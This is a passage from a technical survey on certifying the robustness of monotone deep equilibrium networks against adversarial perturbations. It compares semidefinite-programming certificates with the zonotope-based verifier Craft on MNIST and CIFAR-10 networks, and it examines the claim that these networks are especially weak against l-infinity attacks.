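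The published justification of the Lipschitz Model relies on a claim that does not follow from monotonicity. The appendix adds the constraint ||r|| ≤ ||C|| ||u|| to help the solver, and derives it from the claim that (I - W'D)^(-1) never lengthens a vector. For example, the 2×2 matrix W with 3 in its upper right corner, -3 in its lower left and zeros elsewhere satisfies the monotone condition with m = 1, but if only the first neuron is active, the inverse maps (1, 0) to (1, 3). The added constraint could therefore exclude genuine slopes and make the computed upper bound too low. It is unknown whether this happened for the trained network. The images certified in the experiment are unaffected, because the Robustness Model also certified all of them without using this constraint.

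### Results for one network

Chen's team tested the models on a single fully connected monDEQ with 87 hidden neurons. They set m to 20 and otherwise used Winston and Kolter's training settings. They evaluated the first 100 MNIST test images, 99 of which the network labeled correctly. For comparison, they ran a PGD attack and calculated how many images the older bound from Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter could certify.

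The table gives the share of the 100 images that each method certified and the share that the network still labeled correctly under attack. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals or limits.

| Norm and radius | Robustness Model | Ellipsoid Model | Lipschitz Model | Older Lipschitz bound | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.1 | 99% (above 94) | 99% (above 94) | 91% (above 83) | 91% | 99% (above 94) |
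| l-infinity, 0.01 | 99% (above 94) | 92% (above 84) | 24% (16 to 34) | 0% | 99% (above 94) |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 24% (16 to 34) | 0% (below 4) | 0% (below 4) | 0% | 82% (73 to 89) |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 0% (below 4) | 0% (below 4) | 0% (below 4) | 0% | 15% (8 to 24) |
| Running time | 1,350 s per image | 500 s per image | About 1,500 s in total | Negligible | Not reported |

At l2 radius 0.1 and l-infinity radius 0.01, the Robustness Model certified every image that the network labeled correctly. The lower and upper limits on robust accuracy are equal in both cases, so robust accuracy on these 100 images is 99%. At l-infinity radius 0.1, the attack succeeded on most images, and none of the models certified any image.

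The first test image, a 7, illustrates the Ellipsoid Model. For l2 radius 0.1, the whole ellipsoid lies on the side where 7 scores higher than 3. For l-infinity radius 0.1, the ellipsoid crosses the line where the two scores are equal, so the model fails to certify the image. The image is indeed not robust at this radius, because PGD found an image in the ball that the network classifies as a 3.

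The confidence intervals account for the small number of images but not for variation between networks. Another training run or another value of m might give different rates.

Precise certification was slow on the laptop that Chen's team used. Each SDP in the Robustness Model took about 150 seconds, and an image can require nine of them. The defense slides *Robustness Verification of ReLU Networks using Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, 2022) list total times for 100 images of 37.5 hours for the Robustness Model, 14 hours for the Ellipsoid Model and half an hour for the Lipschitz Model.

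### A certificate in numbers

The Lipschitz Model's rule is simple enough to work through by hand. Before an image enters the network, the software subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides the result by 0.3081. A radius of 0.1 on the original 0-to-1 pixel scale is therefore 0.1/0.3081 = 0.325 on the network's scale.

For the l2 norm, Chen's team obtained a Lipschitz bound of 4.67, so within a ball of radius 0.325 no score can change by more than 4.67 × 0.325 = 1.52. In the worst case, the correct label's score falls and a competitor's rises by this amount, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 3.03. An image with a lead of 4 passes, and its lead stays at or above 0.97 throughout the ball.

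The older bound is 4.80, which raises the required lead to 3.12. Both bounds certified 91 images, so no correctly labeled image had a lead between the two required leads. Replacing the 2 in this rule with the factor of √2 derived earlier for the l2 norm would have helped more than the sharper bound did, because it would have lowered the required lead to 2.14.

For the l-infinity norm, the new bound is 108.84. A radius of 0.01 becomes 0.0325, so each score can change by up to 3.53 and the lead must exceed 7.07. The image with a lead of 4 now fails, and only 24 of the 100 images had a large enough lead. At radius 0.05, the lead must exceed 35.3, and no image met that requirement.

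The older l-infinity bound of 824.14 requires a lead of 53.5 even at radius 0.01. Its calculation multiplies ||U||/m by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, to convert from the l2 norm, and then by a norm of C suited to l-infinity changes. Each step assumes its own worst case, and one perturbation rarely produces them all at once. The Lipschitz Model treats the input, the hidden features and the scores together, which reduced the bound by a factor of 7.6. For the l2 norm, where the older calculation needs no conversion, the reduction was under 3%.

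At radius 0.01, even the improved l-infinity bound certified only 24 images, while the Robustness Model certified 99. The bound has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in a region that contains all the test images, and the certification rule then assumes that two scores move in opposite directions at that slope. The Robustness Model covers one small ball and calculates the difference between two particular scores directly.

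Chen later described a version that computes a separate Lipschitz bound for each of the ten scores. The required lead is then the radius times the sum of the bounds for the two labels being compared. This can help when some scores are less sensitive than others, but it requires solving ten SDPs instead of one.

### The undecided images

At l-infinity radius 0.05, the best certificate certified 24 images as robust, while 82 survived the attack. The other 58 surviving images were undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 24% and 82%.

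Later tests on the same network narrowed this range from both sides. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, ran their own PGD attack, under which only 75 images were still correctly classified, so the first attack had missed at least seven vulnerable images. Their verifier, which tracks sets of possible solver states, certified 30 images in much less time, including at least six that the SDP had failed to certify. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 30% and 75%.

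Müller and colleagues also ran the Robustness Model at more radii and on a second network with 40 hidden neurons. Each cell gives the number of images, out of 100, that the SDP certified, followed by the number that survived the attack.

| l-infinity radius | 87 neurons | 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 98 |
| 0.02 | 92 / 98 | 88 / 95 |
| 0.05 | 24 / 75 | 18 / 70 |
| 0.07 | 5 / 42 | 5 / 29 |
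| 0.10 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 10 |

For both networks, the SDP leaves few images undecided at the smallest radii and about half at 0.05. At 0.1, few are undecided because the attack succeeds on nearly every image. The method is thus least informative at intermediate radii, where the networks' robustness changes fastest.

The average time per image for the larger network fell from 1,388 seconds at radius 0.01 to 214 seconds at 0.1, probably because the program can stop checking an image as soon as the bound for one wrong label is not negative.

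A tighter relaxation could reduce the number of undecided images. Chen developed a relaxation between the first and second in Lasserre's sequence and tested it on an explicit MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. It lowered the Lipschitz bound from 17.85 to 14.56 but increased the computation time from 2,869 to 12,246 seconds. Random sampling showed that the true constant was at least 9.69. For monDEQs, Chen reported results only from Shor's relaxation.

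Another option is to add constraints. For explicit networks, *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* restricts the activations directly, in addition to the ReLU conditions. The published Robustness Model has no separate bounds on the hidden features. If a method that needs less computation could first prove lower and upper bounds on each feature, adding them would keep the certificate valid and might tighten it.

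### Why the method has stayed small

Chen's team used the commercial solver Mosek and wrote that it can handle matrices with fewer than 5,000 rows. By that measure alone, the Robustness Model could handle an MNIST network with about 4,200 hidden neurons. But Müller and colleagues put the practical limit at 87 hidden neurons, the size of the network in the original experiment.

Larger images quickly use up the available rows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, one for each color in each pixel. The Lipschitz Model includes the inputs twice, so it would exceed 5,000 rows from the inputs alone. The Robustness Model would still fit for a small network but would take too long to run. With 800 hidden features, its matrix would have 3,873 rows. If the time grows with the cube of the number of rows, which is optimistic for this type of solver, each SDP would take more than three and a half hours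 on the same laptop, and one image can require nine SDPs.

Faster SDP methods exist for explicit networks. Dathathri and colleagues developed a first-order method, which takes many quick gradient steps instead of repeatedly solving large systems of equations. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations, and each step needs a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the layers. According to Chen's team, this efficiency depends on the layer structure. Computing the same gradients in a monDEQ requires solving fixed-point equations, so the existing software can't be used directly. They considered an adaptation worth trying but "not straightforward". The obstacle is practical, and their argument doesn't rule out such a method.

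The single implicit layer, which Chen's team present as an advantage for certification, can also prevent a large SDP from being split into smaller ones. In an explicit network, this split is often possible because each neuron's equation involves only its own layer and the one before. Chen gives the example of two layers with ten neurons each, where the second relaxation needs one matrix with 231 rows or, after splitting, ten with 78 rows. In a fully connected monDEQ, each neuron's equation contains every hidden feature and every pixel, so the problem does not split in this way.

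Convolutional monDEQs are more promising in this respect. A convolution connects each feature only to its neighbors, so it is equivalent to a large weight matrix of mostly zeros. Chen's team therefore proposed extending their models with sparse polynomial optimization, a set of techniques that exploit these zeros. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies this approach to neural networks and also notes that semidefinite programming scales worse than linear programming.

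There seems to be no published SDP certificate for a convolutional monDEQ. In December 2022, Chen still listed first-order algorithms as future work. Progress on explicit networks has also been limited. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) wrote that the best SDP implementations reach shallow networks with hundreds of neurons per layer, and proposed estimating Lipschitz constants by sampling instead. In their tests on small networks with known Lipschitz constants, the SDP bound was well above the exact value.

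Müller and colleagues verified convolutional monDEQs using sets called zonotopes instead of SDPs. They certified images for a network with 648 hidden features on MNIST and one with 800 on CIFAR-10. Chen's web page for the 2021 paper now describes the zonotope method as the state of the art.

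## Set-based verification of the fixed-point solver

Semidefinite certificates do not depend on how a solver finds the features. *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller, Staab and colleagues, 2021) introduces Craft, a verifier built on the solver itself. Craft runs the iteration on the whole perturbation ball at once, so each step produces a set of feature vectors instead of one. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the final set, the image is robust. All figures that follow come from the 2023 revision, *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, which extends the theory and updates some results.

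### Computing with sets

The exact set of features that a ball of inputs can produce is usually too complicated to compute. Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it. According to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), this is valid if every operation on shapes returns a shape that contains all the true outputs. The resulting shape may be larger than the exact set, but any property proved for the whole shape also holds for the network.

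The simplest shape is a box, which gives each feature a lower and an upper limit but doesn't record how the features are related. For example, if two features equal the same pixel, which ranges from -1 to 1, their difference is always 0, but the box only shows that it lies between -2 and 2.

Zonotopes preserve such relations. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a center and adding any multiple from -1 to 1 of each of several fixed vectors, called generators. In the example, the single generator (1, 1) moves both features by the same amount, so their difference stays 0.

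Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix is exact, because it only requires multiplying the center and the generators. ReLU is also exact for a neuron whose input cannot change sign. Otherwise the verifier has to approximate it. For example, if the input v ranges from -1 to 1, ReLU(v) lies between v/2 and v/2 + 1/2, so the verifier uses v/2 + 1/4 and adds a generator of length 1/4 to cover the error. Each iteration can add one generator per neuron.

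### The containment test

Unlike an explicit network, a fixed-point solver has no final step after which the verifier can stop. The set after 50 steps must contain the solver's 50th iterates but may not contain the solutions. Craft therefore continues iterating until a new set lies entirely inside an earlier one.

To see why this is enough, suppose one solver step takes a set S and produces a set T that lies inside S. For any input in the ball, the step sends every feature vector in S into T. Since T is inside S, a solver that starts in T never leaves it. The solver converges to the one true solution for that input, and T includes its boundary, so the solution is in T. T therefore contains the true solutions for all inputs in the ball.

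The test can fail even when every calculation is exact. For the neuron z = ReLU(-2z + x) with x between 2.4 and 3.6, the solutions x/3 range from 0.8 to 1.2. Each step moves z a quarter of the way to ReLU(-2z + x), which gives (z + x)/4. Starting from 1, the solution for x = 3, the first two sets are [0.85, 1.15] and about [0.81, 1.19]. The sets keep growing toward [0.8, 1.2] without reaching it, so no set lies inside an earlier one and the test never passes.

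Craft avoids this by enlarging its sets. Enlarging [0.85, 1.15] to [0.7, 1.3] makes the next set [0.775, 1.225], which lies inside the enlarged set, so the test passes. In an experiment with a network of 87 hidden neurons, turning off the enlargement cut the number of images that passed the test from 100 to 50, and the number certified from 30 to 9.

Standard program analysis instead merges all the states in which a loop might stop. Müller and colleagues compared the approaches on a short program that approximates square roots. For inputs from 16 to 25, whose roots range from 4 to 5, Craft's enclosure was 3.89 to 5.10. The standard method diverged and gave no upper bound.

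### Tightening the enclosure

A set that passes the containment test is often too loose to certify the label, but Craft can shrink it by continuing to iterate. A solver step leaves a true solution unchanged, so if one set contains all the solutions, the next one does too, even if it doesn't lie inside the previous set. In the example, the next set is about [0.794, 1.206]. When Müller and colleagues required the set used for certification to pass the containment test itself, Craft certified none of the 100 images.

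Craft uses a different solver for each phase. It looks for containment with Peaceman-Rachford splitting, which carries a second vector alongside z, and the test has to hold for both. For tightening, it usually switches to the damped iteration

z → ReLU((1 - α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

Here any step size α from 0 to 1 preserves the enclosure, so Craft searches for the best value for each image. Using Peaceman-Rachford splitting throughout certified 27 images instead of 30. The damped iteration alone certified 26, but without a formal guarantee, because it is known to converge on this network only for α below 0.0125 and Craft found containment only at values outside that range.

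Finally, Craft computes the correct label's smallest lead over each wrong one. If an image narrowly fails, Craft unrolls up to 40 solver steps and adjusts the slopes of the ReLU approximations by gradient descent. This raised the number of certified images from 24 to 30.

### Which guarantees the proof uses

The proof needs each input to have exactly one solution and the solver to converge to it. The monotone condition guarantees both. In a generic DEQ, the test can pass while missing a solution. For the neuron z = ReLU(2z + c) with c between -1.01 and -0.99, one plain iteration maps the interval [0, 0.1] to the single point 0, so the test passes. But there is a second solution near 1, outside the enclosure, and it may give a different label.

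Such a result would still apply to plain iteration, which can never leave the set if it starts inside it. But Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration take different steps and could end at the other solution.

Convergence matters even when the solution is unique, because Craft compares each new set with up to ten earlier ones, several steps apart. For example, iterating z = ReLU(-2z + c) without damping, with c from 2.9 to 3.1, maps the interval [2.5, 3.5] to 0 and then to [2.9, 3.1], which lies inside the starting interval. A containment test across two steps would pass, even though the true solutions are all near 1. For this neuron, the monDEQ theory guarantees convergence only for step sizes below 2/3, so it doesn't cover the undamped iteration, which has step size 1.

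The containment proof does not require monotonicity itself. *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) constrains a DEQ differently but also guarantees a unique solution and convergence of plain iteration. The proof would apply to these models too, given sound set versions of their activation functions. For DEQs with several solutions, Borisevich proposes following one chosen solution as the input moves along a path. This selects a solution for one input at a time, whereas a robustness certificate must cover every input in the ball.

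### Making containment cheap to check

Checking whether one box lies inside another only requires comparing their limits. The same check is much harder for zonotopes, because many combinations of generators can reach the same point, and the check must find a permissible combination for every corner of the inner set. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe the problem as coNP-hard, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely to exist. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, listing the corners is essentially the best exact method, and its running time grows exponentially with the dimension.

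Sadraddini and Tedrake's *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives a sufficient condition for one polytope to contain another, which a linear program can check. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff proved why this condition is so accurate in practice in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024). Each check took Müller and colleagues over 500 seconds on average with only 40 hidden neurons, although the method is known in control theory for being fast. Craft may need hundreds of these checks per image.

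A faster general-purpose containment test may not help. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with the best known accuracy factor. But the algorithm shows only that the inner set fits into an enlarged copy of the outer one, and the enlargement grows with the dimension, while Craft has to detect much smaller differences.

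Müller and colleagues therefore restricted the outer set. Their new relaxation, the CH-Zonotope (M-Zonotope in the 2021 version), has the form

Aν + diag(b)η + a, with every entry of ν and η between -1 and 1.

The vector a is the center, the columns of A are generators, and b gives the size of an added box. For the outer set, A must be square and invertible. Each vector is then a combination of the generators in exactly one way, so no search for the coefficients is needed.

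For example, let the outer set have generators (2, 2) and (1, -1), and let the inner set have the same center and generators (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). The vector (1, 1) is 0.5 times the first outer generator, and (0.5, 0) is 0.125 times the first plus 0.25 times the second. The coefficients sum to 0.625 for the first outer generator and 0.25 for the second. Neither sum exceeds 1, so the outer set contains the inner set.

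With boxes and different centers, the test for an inner set with A', b' and a' is that every entry of

|A⁻¹A'|1 + |A⁻¹diag(max(0, |a' - a| + b' - b))|1

is at most 1, where 1 after a matrix means a vector of ones and the bars mean absolute values. The second term covers whatever part of the inner box and the shift of the center the outer box cannot absorb. Passing proves containment, but failing proves nothing.

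The box also holds the ReLU errors, since each affects only one feature. The next matrix multiplication turns the box into ordinary generators, so A is no longer square. Every three to five steps, Craft restores the required form by a procedure called consolidation. It uses principal component analysis to find the main directions of the existing generators. It then writes each old generator in terms of these directions and sums the absolute values of the coefficients along each one, which gives a slightly larger set with fewer generators.

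The new check takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, compared with the sixth power for the linear program. With 40 neurons, it was more than 10,000 times faster and on average 1.8% less precise.

### Results on normally trained networks

Müller and colleagues trained seven monDEQs on image data with m = 20 and without attacks or certificates in the loss. They tested each on the first 100 test images against l-infinity perturbations of radius 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 (about 0.008) for CIFAR-10.

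| Network | Hidden features | Correct | Correct under PGD | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 96 | 73 | 24 | 13.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
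| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

The convolutional networks were the easiest to certify, which surprised Müller and colleagues. They left 12 images undecided on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 54 for the fully connected MNIST network with 200 neurons. One possible reason is that fewer errors add up when the connections are local. However, the CIFAR-10 networks are weak classifiers. The convolutional one labels 55% of images correctly, compared with 89% for Winston and Kolter's largest monDEQ.

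The next table compares Craft with the SDP-based Robustness Model on the two smallest networks, with Craft's result first in each cell.

| l-infinity radius | 40 neurons: certified | 40 neurons: seconds | 87 neurons: certified | 87 neurons: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98 / 98 | 0.97 / 401.5 | 99 / 98 | 1.40 / 1,388 |
| 0.02 | 94 / 88 | 8.82 / 357.7 | 98 / 92 | 2.66 / 1,187 |
| 0.05 | 36 / 18 | 17.2 / 196.4 | 30 / 24 | 15.8 / 599.9 |
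| 0.07 | 8 / 5 | 21.3 / 121.0 | 5 / 5 | 14.5 / 387.6 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 0 | 12.9 / 63.0 | 0 / 0 | 9.8 / 214.5 |

Craft certified at least as many images in every case. The paper summarizes the speedup as two orders of magnitude, but the speedup ranges from about 5 times to about 1,000 times and exceeds 100 times only at the smallest radii. Craft ran on a graphics processor, which may account for part of the speedup.

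At radius 0.02, Craft certified all 98 images that survived the attack on the 87-neuron network, and 94 of 95 on the other. An ordinarily trained monDEQ can therefore be provably robust at small l-infinity radii. By comparison, the Lipschitz bound of Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter certified only 50% of MNIST images at radius 0.0071, after conversion from l2. At 0.05, more than a third of the images were undecided for each of the four fully connected MNIST networks. Craft certified very few images at 0.07 and none at 0.1. Because every network used m = 20, the experiments do not show how certifiability depends on m.

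Craft can also certify whole regions of a small input space. Müller and colleagues trained a monDEQ with 100 neurons to recommend one of five turning actions from the relative position and heading of an approaching aircraft. They split the input space into small pieces and proved that the recommendation was constant within each piece over 82.8% of the relevant region. Most of the uncertified inputs lay where the recommendation changes, but there was also an unexpected pocket surrounded by inputs with a certified "strong right" recommendation.

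### Where precision and size become limits

Craft's sets are not guaranteed to pass the containment test, and accumulated approximation errors could make them grow without bound. In practice, the sets passed for all 100 images on each of the seven image networks, so any certification failures came later, either because the enclosure was too loose to separate the scores or because the image was not robust.

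Consolidation does not seem to be the cause. Müller and colleagues repeated the same solver steps with ordinary zonotopes, omitting consolidation and containment tests. The bounds for uncertified images were practically identical, and no more images would have been certified. The gain from adjusting the ReLU slopes suggests that the ReLU approximation is a more important source of error. Using boxes alone, Craft reached containment in 0.38 seconds per image but certified no images at radius 0.05.

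Craft did not fail at any network size tested. The largest network had 800 hidden features, about nine times as many as the SDP could handle. But the containment check's running time grows with the cube of the number of features, which makes much larger models impractical. With 80,000 features, the check would take about a million times as long as with 800, and the matrix A alone would have 6.4 billion entries.

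## Whether monotone networks are weaker against l-infinity perturbations

In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen's team also draws the general conclusion that DEQs are "much less robust" to l-infinity than to l2 perturbations, "in contrast with classical DNNs", meaning explicit networks.

This conclusion rests on three observations. The monDEQ kept the correct label on 99 of 100 images at l2 radius 0.1. At l-infinity radius 0.1, only 15 images were still classified correctly under the PGD attack, and none could be certified. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had certified explicit MNIST networks at l-infinity radius 0.1 in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*.

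All three observations are correct, but they do not establish a weakness specific to monDEQs. Ordinary explicit networks also do far worse at l-infinity radius 0.1 than at l2 radius 0.1, and the networks in the third observation were trained specifically to resist attacks.

### Equal radii are unequal tests

The l2 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its largest absolute entry, so the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 contains the l2 ball of radius 0.1. Every adversarial example in the l2 ball is therefore also in the l-infinity ball, and no classifier can have higher robust accuracy at l-infinity radius 0.1 than at l2 radius 0.1.

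The l-infinity ball is also much larger than the l2 ball of the same radius. Its corners are 28 times the radius from the center in the l2 norm, so l-infinity radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 allow l2 distances of up to 0.28, 1.4 and 2.8. Attacks with l-infinity PGD move toward these corners because each step changes every pixel according to the sign of its gradient. Even a random point in the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is typically at an l2 distance of about 1.6 from the center.

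By contrast, l2 radius 0.1 is a very mild test. A change of this size, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel by 0.0036, less than one step on a gray scale with 256 levels. The monDEQ also kept 99 labels at l-infinity radius 0.01, although that ball extends almost three times as far in l2 distance as the l2 ball in the test.

### A linear classifier with the same pattern

A linear classifier, which has no fixed-point equation, shows how much the l2 and l-infinity distances can differ. Suppose it chooses between two labels by the sign of w'x + b, and let g = |w'x + b| be the predicted label's lead.

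With an l2 budget of epsilon, the best attack moves the image directly along w, which reduces the lead by epsilon times ||w||_2, the Euclidean length of w. With an l-infinity budget, the best attack changes every pixel by epsilon in whichever direction hurts. This reduces the lead by epsilon times ||w||_1, the sum of the absolute weights. The distances to the decision boundary are therefore

g/||w||_2 in the l2 norm and g/||w||_1 in the l-infinity norm.

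The ratio between them depends on how many pixels affect the classifier's output. In the following examples, every classifier has a lead of 39.2 and a weight vector of length 28.

| Pixels with nonzero weight | Size of each weight | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 49 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

All three classifiers easily withstand l2 changes of 0.1. The first fails at l-infinity radius 0.1, as the monDEQ did on most images, because its sensitivity is spread over all the pixels.

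The same formula approximates the distances for a neural network near a given image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses it to construct an attack. At each step, the attack replaces the network with its local linear approximation, divides each competing label's score gap by the appropriate norm of the gradient difference, and moves toward the nearest boundary.

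### Ordinary explicit networks

One can compare robustness in two norms without choosing radii by measuring the median adversarial distance, the perturbation size at which a classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) did this for several MNIST classifiers in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, using the smallest adversarial perturbation that many attacks found for each image.

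| Classifier | Median l2 distance | Median l-infinity distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 14 |
| Network trained against l-infinity attacks | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Convolutional network that rounds pixels to 0 or 1 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbor | 1.5 | 0.19 | 8 |

The ordinary convolutional network resembles the monDEQ. Its median l2 distance is 11 times the radius of 0.1 in Chen's test, but at l-infinity radius 0.1 the attacks fool it on more than half of the images. Training against l-infinity attacks quadrupled the l-infinity distance but raised the l2 distance by only about a quarter. The ratio of l2 to l-infinity distance thus varies greatly among explicit networks, and robust training can lower it.

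The monDEQ's ratio is unknown. Under the stronger of the two PGD attacks on the 87-neuron network, 75 images survived at l-infinity radius 0.05 and 42 at 0.07, so the median distance for that attack is between 0.05 and 0.07. This is slightly below the convolutional network's 0.08, but the monDEQ is also small and fully connected.

Given the certificates, the median l2 distance must be above 0.1. It cannot exceed 28 × 0.07, or about 2, because every adversarial example within l-infinity radius 0.07 is also within that l2 distance. The ratio of l2 to l-infinity distance could therefore be anything from about 1.4 to 28, and the convolutional network's ratio of 14 is well inside this range.

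### How the contrasting networks were trained

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang tested three explicit networks, each trained for robustness in a different way. The first had two layers and was trained with a penalty on a provable bound on its gradient. The second also had two layers and was trained to minimize a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The third had four layers and was trained partly on adversarial examples from a PGD attack with l-infinity radius 0.3, three times the radius used in the evaluation.

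Chen's team trained their monDEQ without attacks or certificates in the loss, so the networks they compare differ in both architecture and training.

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) provides a way to separate the two. Wong and Kolter trained one explicit convolutional architecture both ordinarily and by minimizing a provable bound on the worst-case loss. The table combines their results with those of the other two papers.

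| MNIST network | Training | Error under PGD, l-infinity radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| monDEQ, 87 neurons | Ordinary | 85% |
| Explicit, convolutional | Ordinary | 81.68% |
| Explicit, convolutional | Provable bound on loss | 4.11% |
| Explicit, two layers | Penalty on gradient bound | 15% |
| Explicit, two layers | Provable bound on loss | 18% |
| Explicit, four layers | PGD examples | 9% |

For the same convolutional architecture, robust training lowered the error by almost 78 percentage points. The two ordinarily trained networks, one implicit and one explicit, differed by about 3 points. This difference is well within the uncertainty from testing 100 images, since the 95% confidence interval for the monDEQ's error runs from 76% to 92%.

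This comparison is also inexact, because the stronger attack that raised the monDEQ's error to 92% was not run on the convolutional network. Convolution may also help, since with similar robust training the fully connected two-layer network had an error of 18%, against 4.11% for the convolutional one. The monDEQ might therefore be somewhat weaker or stronger than an explicit network of the same size, but a difference as large as the one Chen's team describes appears only when the explicit networks have robust training.

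The cited work also reports no l2 results, but its l-infinity certificates also cover the l2 ball of the same radius, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. Since 80% to 82% of images are certified at l-infinity radius 0.1, the gap between the norms at that radius can be at most about 20 points. The gap for the monDEQ was 84 points. These particular networks therefore do differ, but their training is enough to explain the difference.

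### What the monotone guarantee leaves open

Controlling monotonicity guarantees robustness in l2 but not in l-infinity, as Chen's team also conclude. This is a narrower claim than saying that monotone networks are weaker against l-infinity perturbations. Monotonicity is defined by an inner product, which also defines l2 length, and the resulting sensitivity bound is an l2 bound. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) describes the monDEQ as the Euclidean version of a more general construction.

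The proof of the bound ||U||/m shows where the l-infinity guarantee becomes weaker. Before it uses any norm for the input, it establishes

||Δz|| ≤ ||UΔx||/m.

Converting the bound from l2 to l-infinity raises it by a factor of at most 28, the square root of the number of pixels. The factor depends on the input weights U, and it reaches 28 only if the direction U stretches most is one in which all pixels change by the same amount.

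The published Lipschitz bounds exaggerate this loss. For Chen's network, the older method gave 4.80 for l2 and 824 for l-infinity, which is 172 times as large. But the largest change in any score is at most the l2 length of the change in all the scores, so the l2 bound of 4.80 implies an l-infinity bound of 28 × 4.80, or 134. The SDP lowered this only to 109.

Under the √2 rule, the older bound could also have certified at least 24 images at l-infinity radius 0.01, instead of the reported zero. The l-infinity ball of that radius fits inside an l2 ball of radius 0.28, which is 0.909 on the network's normalized scale, so the older bound requires a lead of √2 × 4.80 × 0.909, or 6.2. The certification rule that Chen's team used with the SDP bound required a larger lead, 7.07, and 24 images met it.

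At l-infinity radius 0.1, the same calculation requires a lead of 62, and no image had a lead above 35.3. The factor of 28 is enough to reduce the number of Lipschitz certificates from at least 91 at l2 radius 0.1 to none. It could also explain the successful attacks, because the linear classifier's actual distances differ by the same factor. Geometry could therefore explain the entire measured difference, though the data do not show that it does.

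Monotonicity might still contribute to any weakness against l-infinity perturbations. A limit on l2 sensitivity does not push a network to concentrate its sensitivity on a few pixels, so the network could end up like the first linear classifier. However, fixing m alone does not impose such a limit.

If l2 constraints weakened l-infinity robustness in implicit networks, they should also weaken it in the explicit Lipschitz layers that Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) placed in the same family as monDEQs in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*.

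Replacing the l2 condition with an l-infinity condition has improved robustness little by itself. In *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, networks with the l-infinity condition were about as robust as monDEQs to gradient attacks on MNIST unless training also strongly penalized their Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, the network trained without this penalty had 39% accuracy under a one-step attack at l-infinity radius 0.1, compared with 35% for the monDEQ.

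### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment seems to have trained monDEQs and explicit networks the same way and then measured their adversarial distances in both norms. Chen's team tested only one monDEQ, though in both norms, and Schott's team, which also used both, tested no equilibrium models. Comparisons based on certified training use networks already trained to resist perturbations.

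Croce and Hein used a design that suits this question. For each dataset, they took an ordinary network, one trained against l-infinity attacks and one trained against l2 attacks. They attacked each network in both norms at five radii, chosen separately for each norm so that accuracy ranged from its clean value down to zero.

An experiment to settle the question would apply this design to monDEQs and explicit networks with similar size, connections and clean accuracy, each trained several times. Including generic DEQs would separate the effect of monotonicity from that of implicit depth, and varying m would show whether a stronger monotone condition changes the result. The main measure would be the ratio of l2 to l-infinity distance for each image. A consistently higher ratio for monDEQs than for explicit networks with the same training would support the claim by Chen's team.

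PGD can make networks look more robust in l2 than they are. Across Croce and Hein's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, average accuracy under l-infinity attack was 46.1% with PGD and 45.5% with their own method. Under l2 attack, it was 44.9% with PGD but 35.6% with their method. Schott and colleagues found a more extreme case in the network trained against l-infinity attacks. Its developers had reported a median l2 distance above 5, but a gradient-free attack reduced it to 1.4.

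A first test would only require measuring the median l2 distance for the existing 87-neuron monDEQ. Given the network's l-infinity results, a median near 0.9 would put its ratio of l2 to l-infinity distance close to that of the ordinary convolutional network. A median near 1.8 would put the ratio close to the maximum of 28 and would be the first evidence that monDEQs are unusually sensitive to changes spread across many pixels.

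## Interval bounds computed as a fixed point

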